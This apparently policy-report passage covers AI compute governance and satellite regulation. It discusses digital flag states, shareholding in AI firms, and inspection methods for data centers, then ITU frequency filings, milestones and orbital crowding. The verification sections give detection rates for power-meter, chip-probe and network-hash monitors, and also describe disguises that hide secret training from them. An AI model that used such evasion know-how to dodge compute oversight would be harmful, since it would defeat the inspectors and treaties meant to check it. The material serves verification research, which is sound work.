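Some writers would extend national licensing to the data on satellites. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Under the "digital flag state" proposal, data on a satellite would likewise be subject to the law of the state that registered the satellite. That law would govern who may read the data, when the police can demand it and what happens if it leaks.

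The proposal builds on the jurisdiction that the state of registry already has over the satellite. A European customer whose records are on a Canadian satellite would know that Canadian law applied. A company would not have to work out which country its satellite was flying over, which changes every few minutes.

Shipping also shows a weakness of national licensing, which is that owners can choose the country that regulates them. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for owners who live elsewhere. Satellite companies have slightly less choice, because the registering state must be a launching state, but a small country that wanted the business could probably qualify by procuring the launch. It could then offer weak privacy rules or promise not to ask what the computers were doing.

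Lasers also complicate licensing because they can move a computing job between satellites in a fraction of a second, and a single job might run on satellites from three registries. The customer and operator could simplify this by choosing one registry in the contract, with the operator keeping the data on that state's satellites. Even then, other governments might still apply their own laws. European data protection law, for example, can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it processes their data.

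Countries partly counter flags of convenience by inspecting foreign ships that visit their ports, and they can detain unsafe ones whatever their flag. A country with a ground station could similarly refuse data from satellites whose registry did not meet a minimum standard, though an operator might use a station in another country.

Starmind would make the choice of rule more important. If SpaceX completed the fleet and the United States registered all of it, the digital flag rule would put most of the world's orbital data under American law. American customers might welcome that, but a foreign government would have to accept American jurisdiction whenever it rented time on the system.

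### Buying shares instead of votes

Foreigners have no say in national licensing decisions, but they can still have a financial stake in the outcome. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop advanced AI under their home government's rules, while governments, funds and individuals everywhere can buy shares in them. Foreigners would then profit if the technology succeeded, and would have less reason to sabotage it or start a rival project. Stock markets, company law and investor protections already exist, so the model could start much sooner than a new treaty organization.

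Some governments already own shares in AI companies. Norway's state fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including the large American technology firms, and state funds from Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. If owning shares gave governments control over AI, these countries should already have some.

Foreign governments that own shares in a company probably have very little control over its computers. Shareholders elect the company's directors, but they do not run its computers. Some shares also carry more votes than others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If foreign governments bought all the shares he doesn't own, he could still outvote them.

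A company whose shares carry equal votes would be easier to influence, and a coalition of foreign funds might win a few seats on its board. But the United States can block foreign purchases that it thinks threaten national security, and it is more likely to do so when the buyers would gain real influence. Even after a purchase, the host government could forbid the company to serve the investors' countries or order it to work for the military, and the investors could at most sue for compensation.

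Bostrom's model is more convincing as a way to share profits. Shareholders have a legal claim to dividends, which is a stronger claim than a country gets from a promise to spread the benefits of AI. Listed companies also have to publish their accounts and main risks, although they don't have to disclose what each data center is doing.

Poor countries would have trouble affording a useful number of shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, 0.1% of the shares costs $1 billion, a third of what the UN hopes to raise for its AI fund. A host government that wanted poorer countries' support could require each company to give a small block of shares to a fund for them. The fund could pay for computers and engineers without having voting rights in the companies.

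## What inspectors can learn about a data center

A government cannot learn what an AI company's data centers compute just by owning shares in the company or by leaving oversight to the host state's regulators. Inspectors could find out, but a data center's owner will resist admitting them unless it can protect its secrets, such as customer data and model weights. How much inspectors can learn depends largely on how close they get. They can use satellite images without anyone's permission, but they need some access to meter the power cable and far more to examine the chips and the owner's records.

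### From orbit

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite photographs with official statements about a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, and a satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It first promised to open the center by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase.

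In Memphis, the local utility had published the planned capacity of one new substation, about 150 megawatts. Another substation on the site looked about the same size, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it had a similar capacity, which matched the utility's plans. Estimates based on cooling equipment are much rougher. Epoch AI counted the site's cooling units and estimated its power at 200–500 megawatts. The published figure was 300 megawatts.

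The most important discovery in Memphis came from aerial photographs taken in March 2025. They showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. A foreign government would have needed permission to fly over the site, but it could have made the same count from a sharp satellite image. The case resembles arms control on a small scale because it involved a legal limit, an independent count and a correction.

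Once a data center's roof is on, photographs cannot show how many chips are inside, what type they are or whether they are running. Images from the construction phase sometimes show where the rows of racks will go, so an inspectorate should start collecting them early. Heat-sensing satellites may later help show whether a finished hall is in use. One such satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

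The Federation doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without already knowing where to look, because many resemble warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, and think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. A blind search of a region whose data centers are all known could settle the question cheaply. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could evade an agreement by computing under the sea, and notes that it is unclear whether such centers could be large enough to train leading models.

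### At the power meter

A company usually trains a large AI model on thousands of chips working in step. In each round, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results, and their power use drops by about 30% during the exchange. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. When a model answers users, requests arrive at random times and differ in length, and the software adds new ones as others finish, so power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

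*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether an outsider could find the training rhythm with one meter on a data center's power supply. It used simulated electricity data because real measurements from large sites are proprietary. The simulated center either answered users, as its owner had declared, or secretly trained a large model. In both cases, a few small training jobs ran in the background. The detection method searches for a rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

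Using five minutes of readings, the method caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, and wrongly flagged 1% of honest periods. A simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough, provided it averages each over no more than half a second.

The researchers then simulated eight ways of hiding the training, across 46 settings, and the method still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The most successful disguise, which they tested separately, hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods. But training a leading model takes days to months, which gives inspectors many chances to detect it. After a day, the method had detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Longer observation would not have detected many more, because in about one run in eight the evidence did not build up over time.

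In a test with a very small model, that disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good one. The added cost would deter a company that rents its chips by the hour, but it might not deter a government that has chips to spare and thinks a secret model would give it a decisive advantage.

The simulation is a good reason to test real meters, but not yet to rely on them. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of how power use varies when a data center answers users, and they have not compared it with measurements. Other workloads with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Because the method detects a rhythm, it does not show how large a training run is, so a site permitted to do small runs would set off the alarm even if it obeyed the rules.

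### At the chip's power cable

Two other studies measured real hardware, though only one Nvidia H200 chip at a time. In both, researchers clamped a probe around the chip's power cable to record the current. The owner's software does not control the probe, but it does control the chip's built-in sensors, so a dishonest owner could replay old readings from those sensors.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, during training and while answering prompts, and 25 other conditions, from ordinary non-AI programs to an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights, which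 does not happen when a model answers prompts.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four methods of disguising training. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. An additional rule, which they set so that it flagged none of their honest recordings, raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

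*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), released in November, tested software that learned only the activities the owner had declared, rather than learning to recognize training. The declared activities were answering users and standing idle, and the software flagged everything else, so inspectors would not need to anticipate every disguise. The test used 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings and one small language model. The software caught all 188 hidden training episodes that counted toward the test, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, and usually raised the alarm within about three seconds.

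The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was answering users for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms in that half hour, which is so short that the true rate while answering users could still be as high as six an hour. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a real opponent would keep adjusting them to the detector.

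The greater danger is a detector that fails without anyone noticing. With one incomplete set of reference recordings, the software missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have thought everything was fine. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and regularly run known training on the chip to check that the alarm goes off. The known training should resemble disguised training, because a faulty detector may still catch the obvious kind.

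Detectors also become less reliable on new data. Kimpson used new recordings from the same type of chip to test two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught three disguised training runs but also labeled all genuine processing of users' prompts as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed one of the disguised runs. An inspectorate would probably have to calibrate its equipment at each site and recalibrate it whenever the owner changed chips or software.

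### On the network cables

Power measurements can show that something undeclared is running, but not what it is. To identify it, inspectors need a record of the work that they can trust and that does not reveal the work's contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) presents a design for such a record.

A proposed device would sit on every data cable between the data center and the outside world. It would turn each group of data packets into a hash, a short code that changes if the data is altered but doesn't reveal the contents. Inspectors would keep the codes, and the owner would keep the data. Months later, the inspectors could pick some codes at random. The owner would then have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking, which it couldn't do if it had deleted or changed the data.

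The owner also needs to know that the device sends out only codes. A glass splitter would copy the light in the inspectors' cable, so the owner would receive the same signal as the inspectors and could recalculate every code. Each side could then check the other's equipment without having to trust it.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, so it has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design aims to stop a secret model from leaving the building, but it does not cover traffic between chips, so an owner could still train one inside. In the worst case they calculate, a dishonest owner with 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors could prevent most of this smuggling if they were able to repeat the center's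 calculations exactly.

The record is also useless if data can leave by another route. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden transmitters and unmonitored cables, and presumably stop anyone from walking out with a storage drive. A model could be valuable even if it never left the data center, since its owner might need only a few short answers from it.

### Inside the building

The chip counts and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose would establish how much computing the site could do. An unbroken seal on a cabinet would suggest that nobody had swapped the hardware, but it would not indicate what the hardware had calculated.

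Inspectors can check the calculations by rerunning a sample of them. If the owner declares that a model gave a certain answer at a certain time, inspectors can repeat the calculation on another computer from the same inputs and compare the results. If a fraction *p* of the declarations is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false declaration is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 1% of the declarations are false, 300 checks give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. When 0.1% are false, they need 3,000 checks for the same chance.

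The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data center, so rerunning work takes a smaller share of computing at larger sites. But the same percentage of hidden work amounts to more computing at a large site. If 100,000 chips are equally busy, 0.1% of their work equals all the work of 100 chips. The sample must also come from a complete record, because inspectors cannot select work that the owner never recorded. The network codes and power meters can help reveal such gaps by detecting traffic or electricity use that the declarations do not explain.

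In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on a neutral computer they both trust, which would be the natural place to rerun the work. A manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip so well that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

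Cankaya would use at least three computers instead. The owner trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. They sit in the owner's building, cut off from the outside, and all receive the same data. The computers release a verdict only if their results match, and the verdict can be as short as a list of the codes that broke the rules. A cheat would have to corrupt all the computers in the same way to pass off a false result.

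The computers must also get exactly the same answer as the original chips. This is hard because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. The owner would need to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion parameters in this way, though leading models are much larger.

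Cryptography may eventually make the three computers unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model processing a text of 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip four weeks, or 100 chips about seven hours. A large company could afford this, but such proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

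### Chips that report on themselves

Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, reviews 20 ways of controlling computing and rates how close each is to use. "Near-term" means that a method still needs engineering but no basic research. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so a government laboratory may be further ahead. Some of the most relevant are:

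| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now |
| Metering a site's power | Usable now for rough estimates, near-term for recognizing AI work |
| A register of chips | Near-term |
| Software that checks where a chip is | Near-term |
| Records that let inspectors retrace a training run | Needs research |
| Chips that count their own operations | Needs research |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research |
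| Training that starts only with several governments' digital approval | Speculative |

Checking a chip's location is one of the simpler ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years.

Counting operations is harder because engineers designed the counters in current chips to find faults, and the owner's software can interfere with them. A safer design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor all the data going in and out. It could stop the chip when a license expires, or erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. The remote shutdown in MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project would need something similar.

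Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agreement signed today would therefore have to work without these controls until the early 2030s. Many states would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might reassure them, but the method for doing this is one of the least developed.

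Perfect protection against tampering is probably impossible, and Ansari argues that it is also unnecessary. A well-equipped state could open and alter a single chip in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be slow and would leave traces for inspectors to find. A flaw planted at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect a whole production run.

### Ten false alarms a day

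If an inspectorate monitored 1,000 data centers with equipment that wrongly flagged each honest site on 1% of days, it would get about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. That is more than the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out in a year, so an inspectorate of similar size could not visit a site after every alarm.

Most of the alarms would also be false. If five of the 1,000 sites were secretly training models and the equipment caught 90% of them each day, fewer than a third of the alarms would be true. If only one site were cheating, about one in twelve would be true. After months of fruitless visits, inspectors might stop taking the alarms seriously.

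The false-alarm rates in the experiments would produce many alarms at this scale. In the October simulation, the 1% rate applied to each five-minute period, which means nearly three false alarms per site every day, or about 2,900 a day across 1,000 sites. Judging a whole day's readings together would cut this to one or two. If probes on individual chips could each raise an alarm alone, the November rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce more than 1,100 an hour at a center with 10,000 chips. But a large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could wait until hundreds of probes reacted together before treating it as an alarm.

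Combining different kinds of evidence also helps. The following table assumes that each signal has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a violator on a given day, and that the signals err independently:

| When the inspectorate acts | False alarms a day at 1,000 sites | Chance of catching a violator that day |
|---|---|---|
| One signal raises an alarm | 10 | 90% |
| Two signals both raise an alarm | 0.1 | 81% |
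| At least two of three signals raise an alarm | 0.3 | 97% |

Requiring two alarms out of three produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer violations than relying on one signal, but real signals are never fully independent. A faulty power supply could disturb both the building's meter and the probes on the chips, and a good disguise might defeat both. If the second signal went wrong in one out of ten cases where the first did, requiring both would leave one false alarm a day, instead of the one every ten days expected if the signals were independent. It therefore makes sense to combine a power meter with network records or reruns rather than with another electrical measurement.

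After an alarm, inspectors might first ask the owner for an explanation, then rerun a sample of the work from that hour, and visit the site only if doubts remain. Cankaya points out that governments need to agree on these steps beforehand. The equipment won't deter anyone if owners can blame every alarm on a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating.

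### Which agreements could states check?

States could use today's tools to check compliance with limits on buildings and hardware. Satellite images, permits and visits are enough to enforce a ban on new buildings at known sites or a cap on those sites' power supply. Inspectors with cameras, seals and a list of serial numbers could confirm that a declared stock of chips stays in place, or that a closed center stays closed.

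To check that a data center only runs models for users and does not train them, inspectors would need power meters that work reliably on real buildings. The meters are ordinary equipment, so such checks could become possible fairly soon. A limit on the size of training runs, such as the 10^27 calculations in MacAskill's draft treaty, is much harder to check. Inspectors would need either complete network records and reruns of computations, or chips that count their operations. Rules on what people may use a model for would also require inspectors to examine its inputs and outputs.

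Researchers disagree about how long that equipment would take. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months using existing parts, while Ansari thinks that methods for retracing training runs still need research. Ansari's caution is more convincing, because Cankaya leaves some basic questions open, including how to power the checking computers securely. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious effort seems plausible for network records and reruns, but too short for controls that require replacing the chips.

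A field trial between rival states would answer questions that the laboratory studies cannot. Those studies used simulations or single chips, and the same researchers usually designed both the detector and the disguises. In a trial, the United States and China could each equip several ordinary data centers for the other side to monitor. The host would secretly train models on days of its choice, and an umpire would record those days.

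To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% a day, the two sides would need a trial with about 3,000 days of honest operation and no alarms, for example ten months at ten sites. If the equipment caught 29 out of 29 hidden training runs, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of runs of that kind.

The host's engineers could meanwhile test whether the equipment leaks secrets, and the two governments would learn whether they can agree on the cause of a fault. But each side would be tempted to save its best methods of hiding runs for later. Poor results would therefore be more informative than good ones, unless the organizers also paid independent teams for every run they hid.

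## How orbits and frequencies are claimed

Outsiders can count satellites far more easily than they can check a data center's calculations, because telescopes and radar show what is in orbit. They can also see many planned systems, since governments file the details with the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates frequencies. Earlier filings generally have priority over later ones. Supporters of this rule say companies would not invest in satellites without secure frequencies, while critics say it encourages governments to claim more than they will ever use.

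### From filing to register

A government files with the ITU on a company's behalf. The filing describes the planned orbits, frequencies, transmitting power and service area, and the date the ITU receives it determines the system's place in the queue.

The ITU publishes the filing, and other governments normally have four months to object if they expect interference with their own systems. The two sides then negotiate, which the ITU calls coordination. They might divide the frequencies, or agree that one constellation will switch to a different satellite whenever two satellites line up above the same ground station.

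If Brazil files in March and India files in June for overlapping frequencies, India has to seek Brazil's agreement, even if India's satellites are ready and Brazil has not ordered any. If the talks fail, India can usually still register its system, but it must stop any harmful interference with Brazil's satellites once they are working. Brazil's claim therefore does not keep India out of orbit, but it may deter investors, who cannot know what India will have to give up later.

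The system must begin operating within seven years of the filing. Zhang (2022) explains in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that a communications constellation can meet this deadline with one satellite in one of its planned orbital planes, even if the filing covers thousands. The satellite has to stay there for 90 days. The government then confirms the final details, and the ITU records the frequencies in its Master International Frequency Register, which other governments have to respect.

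The ITU cannot fine anyone or stop a launch. Sandler notes that it coordinates satellites but does not authorize them. Its Radio Regulations Board, twelve experts elected by the member states, can extend deadlines and cancel frequencies that nobody uses. The board's November 2025 agenda (ITU, 2025) included a request to cancel the frequencies of two networks named Solidaridad and a British request for more time to start using two others.

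### Places kept for every country

The main exception to first-come filing is for geostationary satellites. In certain frequency bands, the ITU sets aside frequencies and orbital positions for each country, called planned allotments. Members agreed on a plan for television satellites in 1977, the year after the Bogotá Declaration, and added the Americas in 1983. A 1988 plan for other communications gives every country at least one position, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, to serve its own territory, and these rights do not expire.

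Few countries have used their allotments as planned. A geostationary satellite and its launch typically cost a few hundred million dollars, and a beam that covers only Malawi, for example, would be unlikely to earn that back. The plans also became outdated as technology improved. The 1977 plan gave most European and African countries five television channels each, but by 2000 receivers had improved so much that members could double the number.

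Satellite companies have sought the same bands for beams that cover whole continents. They were supposed to protect the national allotments, but a country's allotment could be degraded if its government did not answer the ITU's letters in time. In 2019 members created a special procedure, under Resolution 170, for countries without a registered satellite in the 1988 bands. In 2025 Angola asked the board to accept eight filings under this procedure on behalf of 16 southern African states, according to the ITU (2025).

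Pooling makes sense because 16 countries could share the cost of one or two satellites. Without the plans, these countries would have had to queue behind every company that had filed since 1988. The allotments preserved an option for latecomers, though these countries took more than three decades to find a way to use it. No such plan exists for low orbits, where most new satellites go, so latecomers there will have to queue behind earlier filers.

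### Tonga's sixteen positions

Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for sixteen geostationary positions. It had no satellites and little need for so much capacity. Tongasat, a company linked to the royal family, planned to rent the positions to foreign operators for about $2 million a year each. Intelsat protested that Tonga was speculating with a common resource, and Tonga eventually settled for six.

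An American company rented some of the positions and used them for Russian satellites. Tonga had no rockets, but it had profited from a rule that favored countries with them. Its success encouraged others to file for satellites they had no firm plans to build, which the industry calls paper satellites. The ITU's staff had to examine each filing, and serious operators had to negotiate over satellites that might never be built.

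In 1997 ITU members cut the time allowed for starting operations from nine years to seven and required governments to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company. The ITU later began charging for processing filings, but the fees only cover its costs. These changes did not address large constellations, where one working satellite could secure the frequencies for thousands. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites.

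### The milestones of 2019

The ITU's members responded by setting deployment milestones at their 2019 radio conference. Their stated aim was a register that "reasonably reflects the actual deployment" of mega-constellations, according to the ITU's *Multiple satellite mega-constellations in low-Earth orbit to provide extensive global telecommunications coverage* (2019). An operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within nine years of filing, 50% within twelve and all of them within fourteen.

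Resolution 35 reduces an operator's rights if it misses a milestone, although some news reports say the operator forfeits them. After nine years, an operator that has missed the target may keep rights to at most ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit. The limit falls to twice the number in orbit after twelve years, and to the number in orbit after fourteen. For example, an operator that files for 1,000 satellites and has 60 in orbit after nine years can keep rights to 600. If it has 200 in orbit after twelve years, it can keep 400, and if it has 350 after fourteen, it can keep 350.

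Reducing a claim to the number of satellites actually launched is a reasonable compromise, because a company that builds slowly keeps the frequencies its customers already use. But it also means that exaggerating carries almost no penalty for the first nine years. A government that will probably launch 500 satellites has little reason not to file for 5,000, since at worst its claim is cut to 500.

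The deadlines are not always firm. Rivada Space Networks, which planned to use two filings by Liechtenstein, had not launched the first 10% of its satellites by 2023. The ITU's board waived that milestone, partly because Rivada had secured financing, according to Via Satellite's *ITU Waives Rivada Constellation Deadline* (2023). It still required 144 satellites by June 2026 and another 144 by September. Since these were twelve-year deadlines, the filings must date from about 2014.

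Liechtenstein then changed operators. In December 2025 its regulator approved a company called Mountain Ridge to bring the frequencies back into use and meet the second milestone (Office for Communications, *Decision on the provisional allocation of frequencies*, 2026). A month later the regulator approved an agreement that gave the British company Open Cosmos access to the frequencies, which shut Rivada out, according to Forrester's *Open Cosmos wins Liechtenstein frequencies* (2026). But Open Cosmos missed its deployment milestones too and asked for another year, according to SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026). The board has since extended the deadline for the second milestone, according to *Frist für liechtensteinisches Satelliten-Filing verlängert* (2026). More than a decade after filing, Liechtenstein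 still has an early place in the queue, although the constellation is less than half built.

The board does refuse some requests. In July 2026 it denied extra time to Globalstar, an American operator using a French filing. Globalstar had blamed a 2009 earthquake that damaged its supplier's Italian factory. *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time* (Forrester, 2026) reports that regulators faulted the company's risk assessment. But if financing is enough for a waiver in one case and a new operator gets more time in another, companies may reasonably expect to negotiate.

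### China's 244,000 satellites

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in more than a dozen constellations. Two of these, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would have 96,714 satellites each. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, called them the largest such filings on record, though Rwanda had claimed more. Hill writes in *Weekly Wrap* that the applicant for both is a research institute that registered in China only on December 30 and has no website.

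*China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) gives a higher total, presumably because it includes earlier filings, and compares it with an estimated 1,300–1,900 Chinese satellites in orbit. The gap has led critics to accuse China of hoarding frequencies (TechNews 科技新報, *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積*, 2026).

The table below treats all 244,000 satellites as if China had filed for them in December 2025. Some of the real deadlines are earlier, and the launch rates don't include replacements for satellites that fail or wear out.

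| Deadline | Share required | Satellites in orbit | Launches needed since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 (estimate) | none | up to 1,900 | |
| December 2034 | 10% | 24,400 | 8 a day |
| December 2037 | 50% | 122,000 | 89 a day |
| December 2039 | 100% | 244,000 | 167 a day |

If China had only 5,000 satellites in orbit after nine years, it could keep at most 50,000 of the 244,000 under a single filing. If it launched no more, that limit would fall to 10,000 after twelve years and 5,000 after fourteen.

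In reality, the ITU applies the milestones to each system separately, so the result depends on which systems the 5,000 satellites belong to. If all of them belonged to CTC-1, that system would keep about 50,000 places, while CTC-2, with no satellites, would have lapsed after seven years. If China instead put them into its two leading broadband constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, it could meet the 10% target for both and keep all of their roughly 28,000 places. One satellite in each CTC system would then preserve only ten places for that system.

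The CTC filings are therefore unlikely to block others forever. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) concludes from their scale that they are not a near-term deployment plan. *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026), a China Daily article, points out that systems must pass a technical review and meet the milestones before their rights are secure. But anyone who files for the same frequencies in 2027 has to coordinate with China and will probably not know until 2034 how much of the plan is real.

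There is better evidence of use in Guowang, for which China filed in 2020. The plan is for 12,992 satellites, with about 1,300 in orbit by the end of 2029, according to *中国低轨卫星互联网，建成啥样了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 上游新闻. That would be almost exactly 10% of the total, nine years after the filing. The milestone seems to have influenced the schedule, or at least the government's choice of target. Qianfan, the other network, had 274 satellites in orbit in early November 2026, with a target of 324 by the end of the year.

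China is also reacting to SpaceX, whose Starlink network has more than 11,000 satellites. A government that expects its rival to fill the queue has a reason to file early and for more than it needs, even if it would prefer that nobody did. Higher fees or a refundable deposit for each satellite would make such filings more expensive, but a deposit small enough for Rwanda to afford would do little to deter China.

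### Radio waves and physical room

The ITU's mandate is to coordinate frequencies and prevent harmful interference, according to its page *Non geostationary satellite systems*. A filing includes the planned orbits because engineers need them to calculate interference, but it does not reserve those orbits. Constellations that use different frequencies can therefore share an altitude without consulting each other through the ITU. If their frequencies overlap, they may have to negotiate for years even when they fly hundreds of kilometers apart.

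Lasers widen this gap because the ITU's radio rules apply only to frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, and the lasers that link satellites typically operate at about 193,000 gigahertz. Starmind, which would use radio only as a backup, therefore needs little of what the ITU allots. The ITU's milestones also apply only to communications services in listed bands, so a satellite that used other frequencies for its commands could avoid them.

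Such satellites would still take up physical space. An operator could fill a useful altitude while hardly needing the frequencies that Tonga and China wanted, and the first-come rule would neither protect nor restrict it. The ITU's members could extend its powers to cover crowding, but Sandler calls any expansion of its mandate into other areas "a political non-starter".

### How many satellites fit?

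Estimates of how many satellites low orbits can safely hold vary widely. Chinese officials and companies often give a total of about 60,000, while MIT researchers have built models in which several million could fit. In 2025, the space debris specialists Hugh Lewis and Donald Kessler warned that much of the region was already too full. In their model, nearly every altitude between 520 and 1,000 kilometers has enough satellites and old rocket stages for collisions to produce debris faster than the atmosphere removes it, so the debris would keep increasing with no natural limit. The United States has licensed almost the same range of altitudes for Starmind.

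The answers differ mainly because the researchers make different assumptions about failures. Suppose 10,000 satellites share a band ten kilometers thick at an altitude of 600 kilometers, moving at 10 kilometers a second relative to each other, and each pair presents a combined target of 100 square meters. If none could steer and their paths were random, the expected rate would be about 260 collisions a year. If every working satellite avoided all the others and 1% were dead, the dead ones would hit each other about once every 39 years. With 5% dead, they would collide about every 19 months.

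The risk of collision rises with the square of the number of satellites. At 20,000 satellites, with 5% dead, there would be a collision about every five months. So an altitude has no fixed capacity, and a regulator that wants to allow more satellites has to demand better reliability. The calculation leaves out fragments, many of which are too small to track and could disable a working satellite.

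Orbital capacity may also shrink because carbon dioxide cools and thins the upper atmosphere, which slows the natural removal of debris. William Parker, Matthew Brown and Richard Linares calculated in 2025 that under high emissions, the number of satellites that could safely operate between 200 and 1,000 kilometers would fall by half to two thirds by 2100. A state that allotted every place today might later have to take some back.

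### Charging for an orbit

Economists would rather put a price on crowding than count the places available in orbit. In a 2020 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed an annual fee for every satellite in orbit. Their model combines the growth of debris with companies' launch decisions. In the model, companies keep launching as long as they expect to earn more than their costs, including the risk of losing the satellite.

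Suppose a company's satellite costs $1 million and earns $150,000 a year after running costs, while the same money would earn 5% elsewhere. Launching another is worthwhile for the company until the annual risk of losing it reaches about 10%. The company does not count the extra risk to others. If 1,000 satellites worth $1 million each are already in orbit, and a new one raises the annual risk of destruction for each by 0.001 percentage points, the expected damage is $10,000 a year. An annual fee of that amount would make the company take the damage into account. With 10,000 satellites in orbit, the same increase in risk would justify an annual fee of $100,000.

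Rao, Burgess and Kaffine calculated that the best fee would rise from about $15,000 per satellite in 2020 to about $235,000 in 2040. They expected the industry to be worth around $3 trillion in 2040 with the fee, compared with around $600 billion without it, because collisions would destroy fewer satellites and companies would spend less on replacing them. Governments could each collect the fee from their own operators and keep the money, provided they all charged the same rate.

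The exact amounts are out of date because the model predates constellations on the scale of Starmind. At the 2040 rate, a million satellites would owe $235 billion a year, which gives some idea of how much the current system leaves out. A real fee would have to vary with altitude, size and reliability. A satellite that falls out of orbit within a year of failing does much less harm than one that stays up for centuries.

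A fee would improve on first-come filing by making operators pay every year to hold an orbit. It would also apply to satellites that use only lasers. But it would apply only to objects in orbit, so it would not discourage paper filings unless governments charged for those too. A country that set a low rate could attract operators, as flag states do in shipping. A high rate would hurt latecomers unless some of the revenue went to them. The fee would work only if both the United States and China joined, but they could start with a small one and adjust it as they learned more.

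### Preparing for Shanghai

The ITU's members can change the radio rules at their next world conference, which meets in Shanghai from October 18 to November 12, 2027 (Dréant, *CMR-2027*, 2026). The United States settled its positions on 20 agenda items in November 2026 (SatNews, *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations*, 2026). Officials said this was much faster than usual and gave them time to win support abroad (Neenan, *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC*, 2026). The European Commission consulted member states from July to September 2026 to find a common position (Burnod, *Commission européenne*, 2026). France's frequency agency was due to present the French position on December 1.

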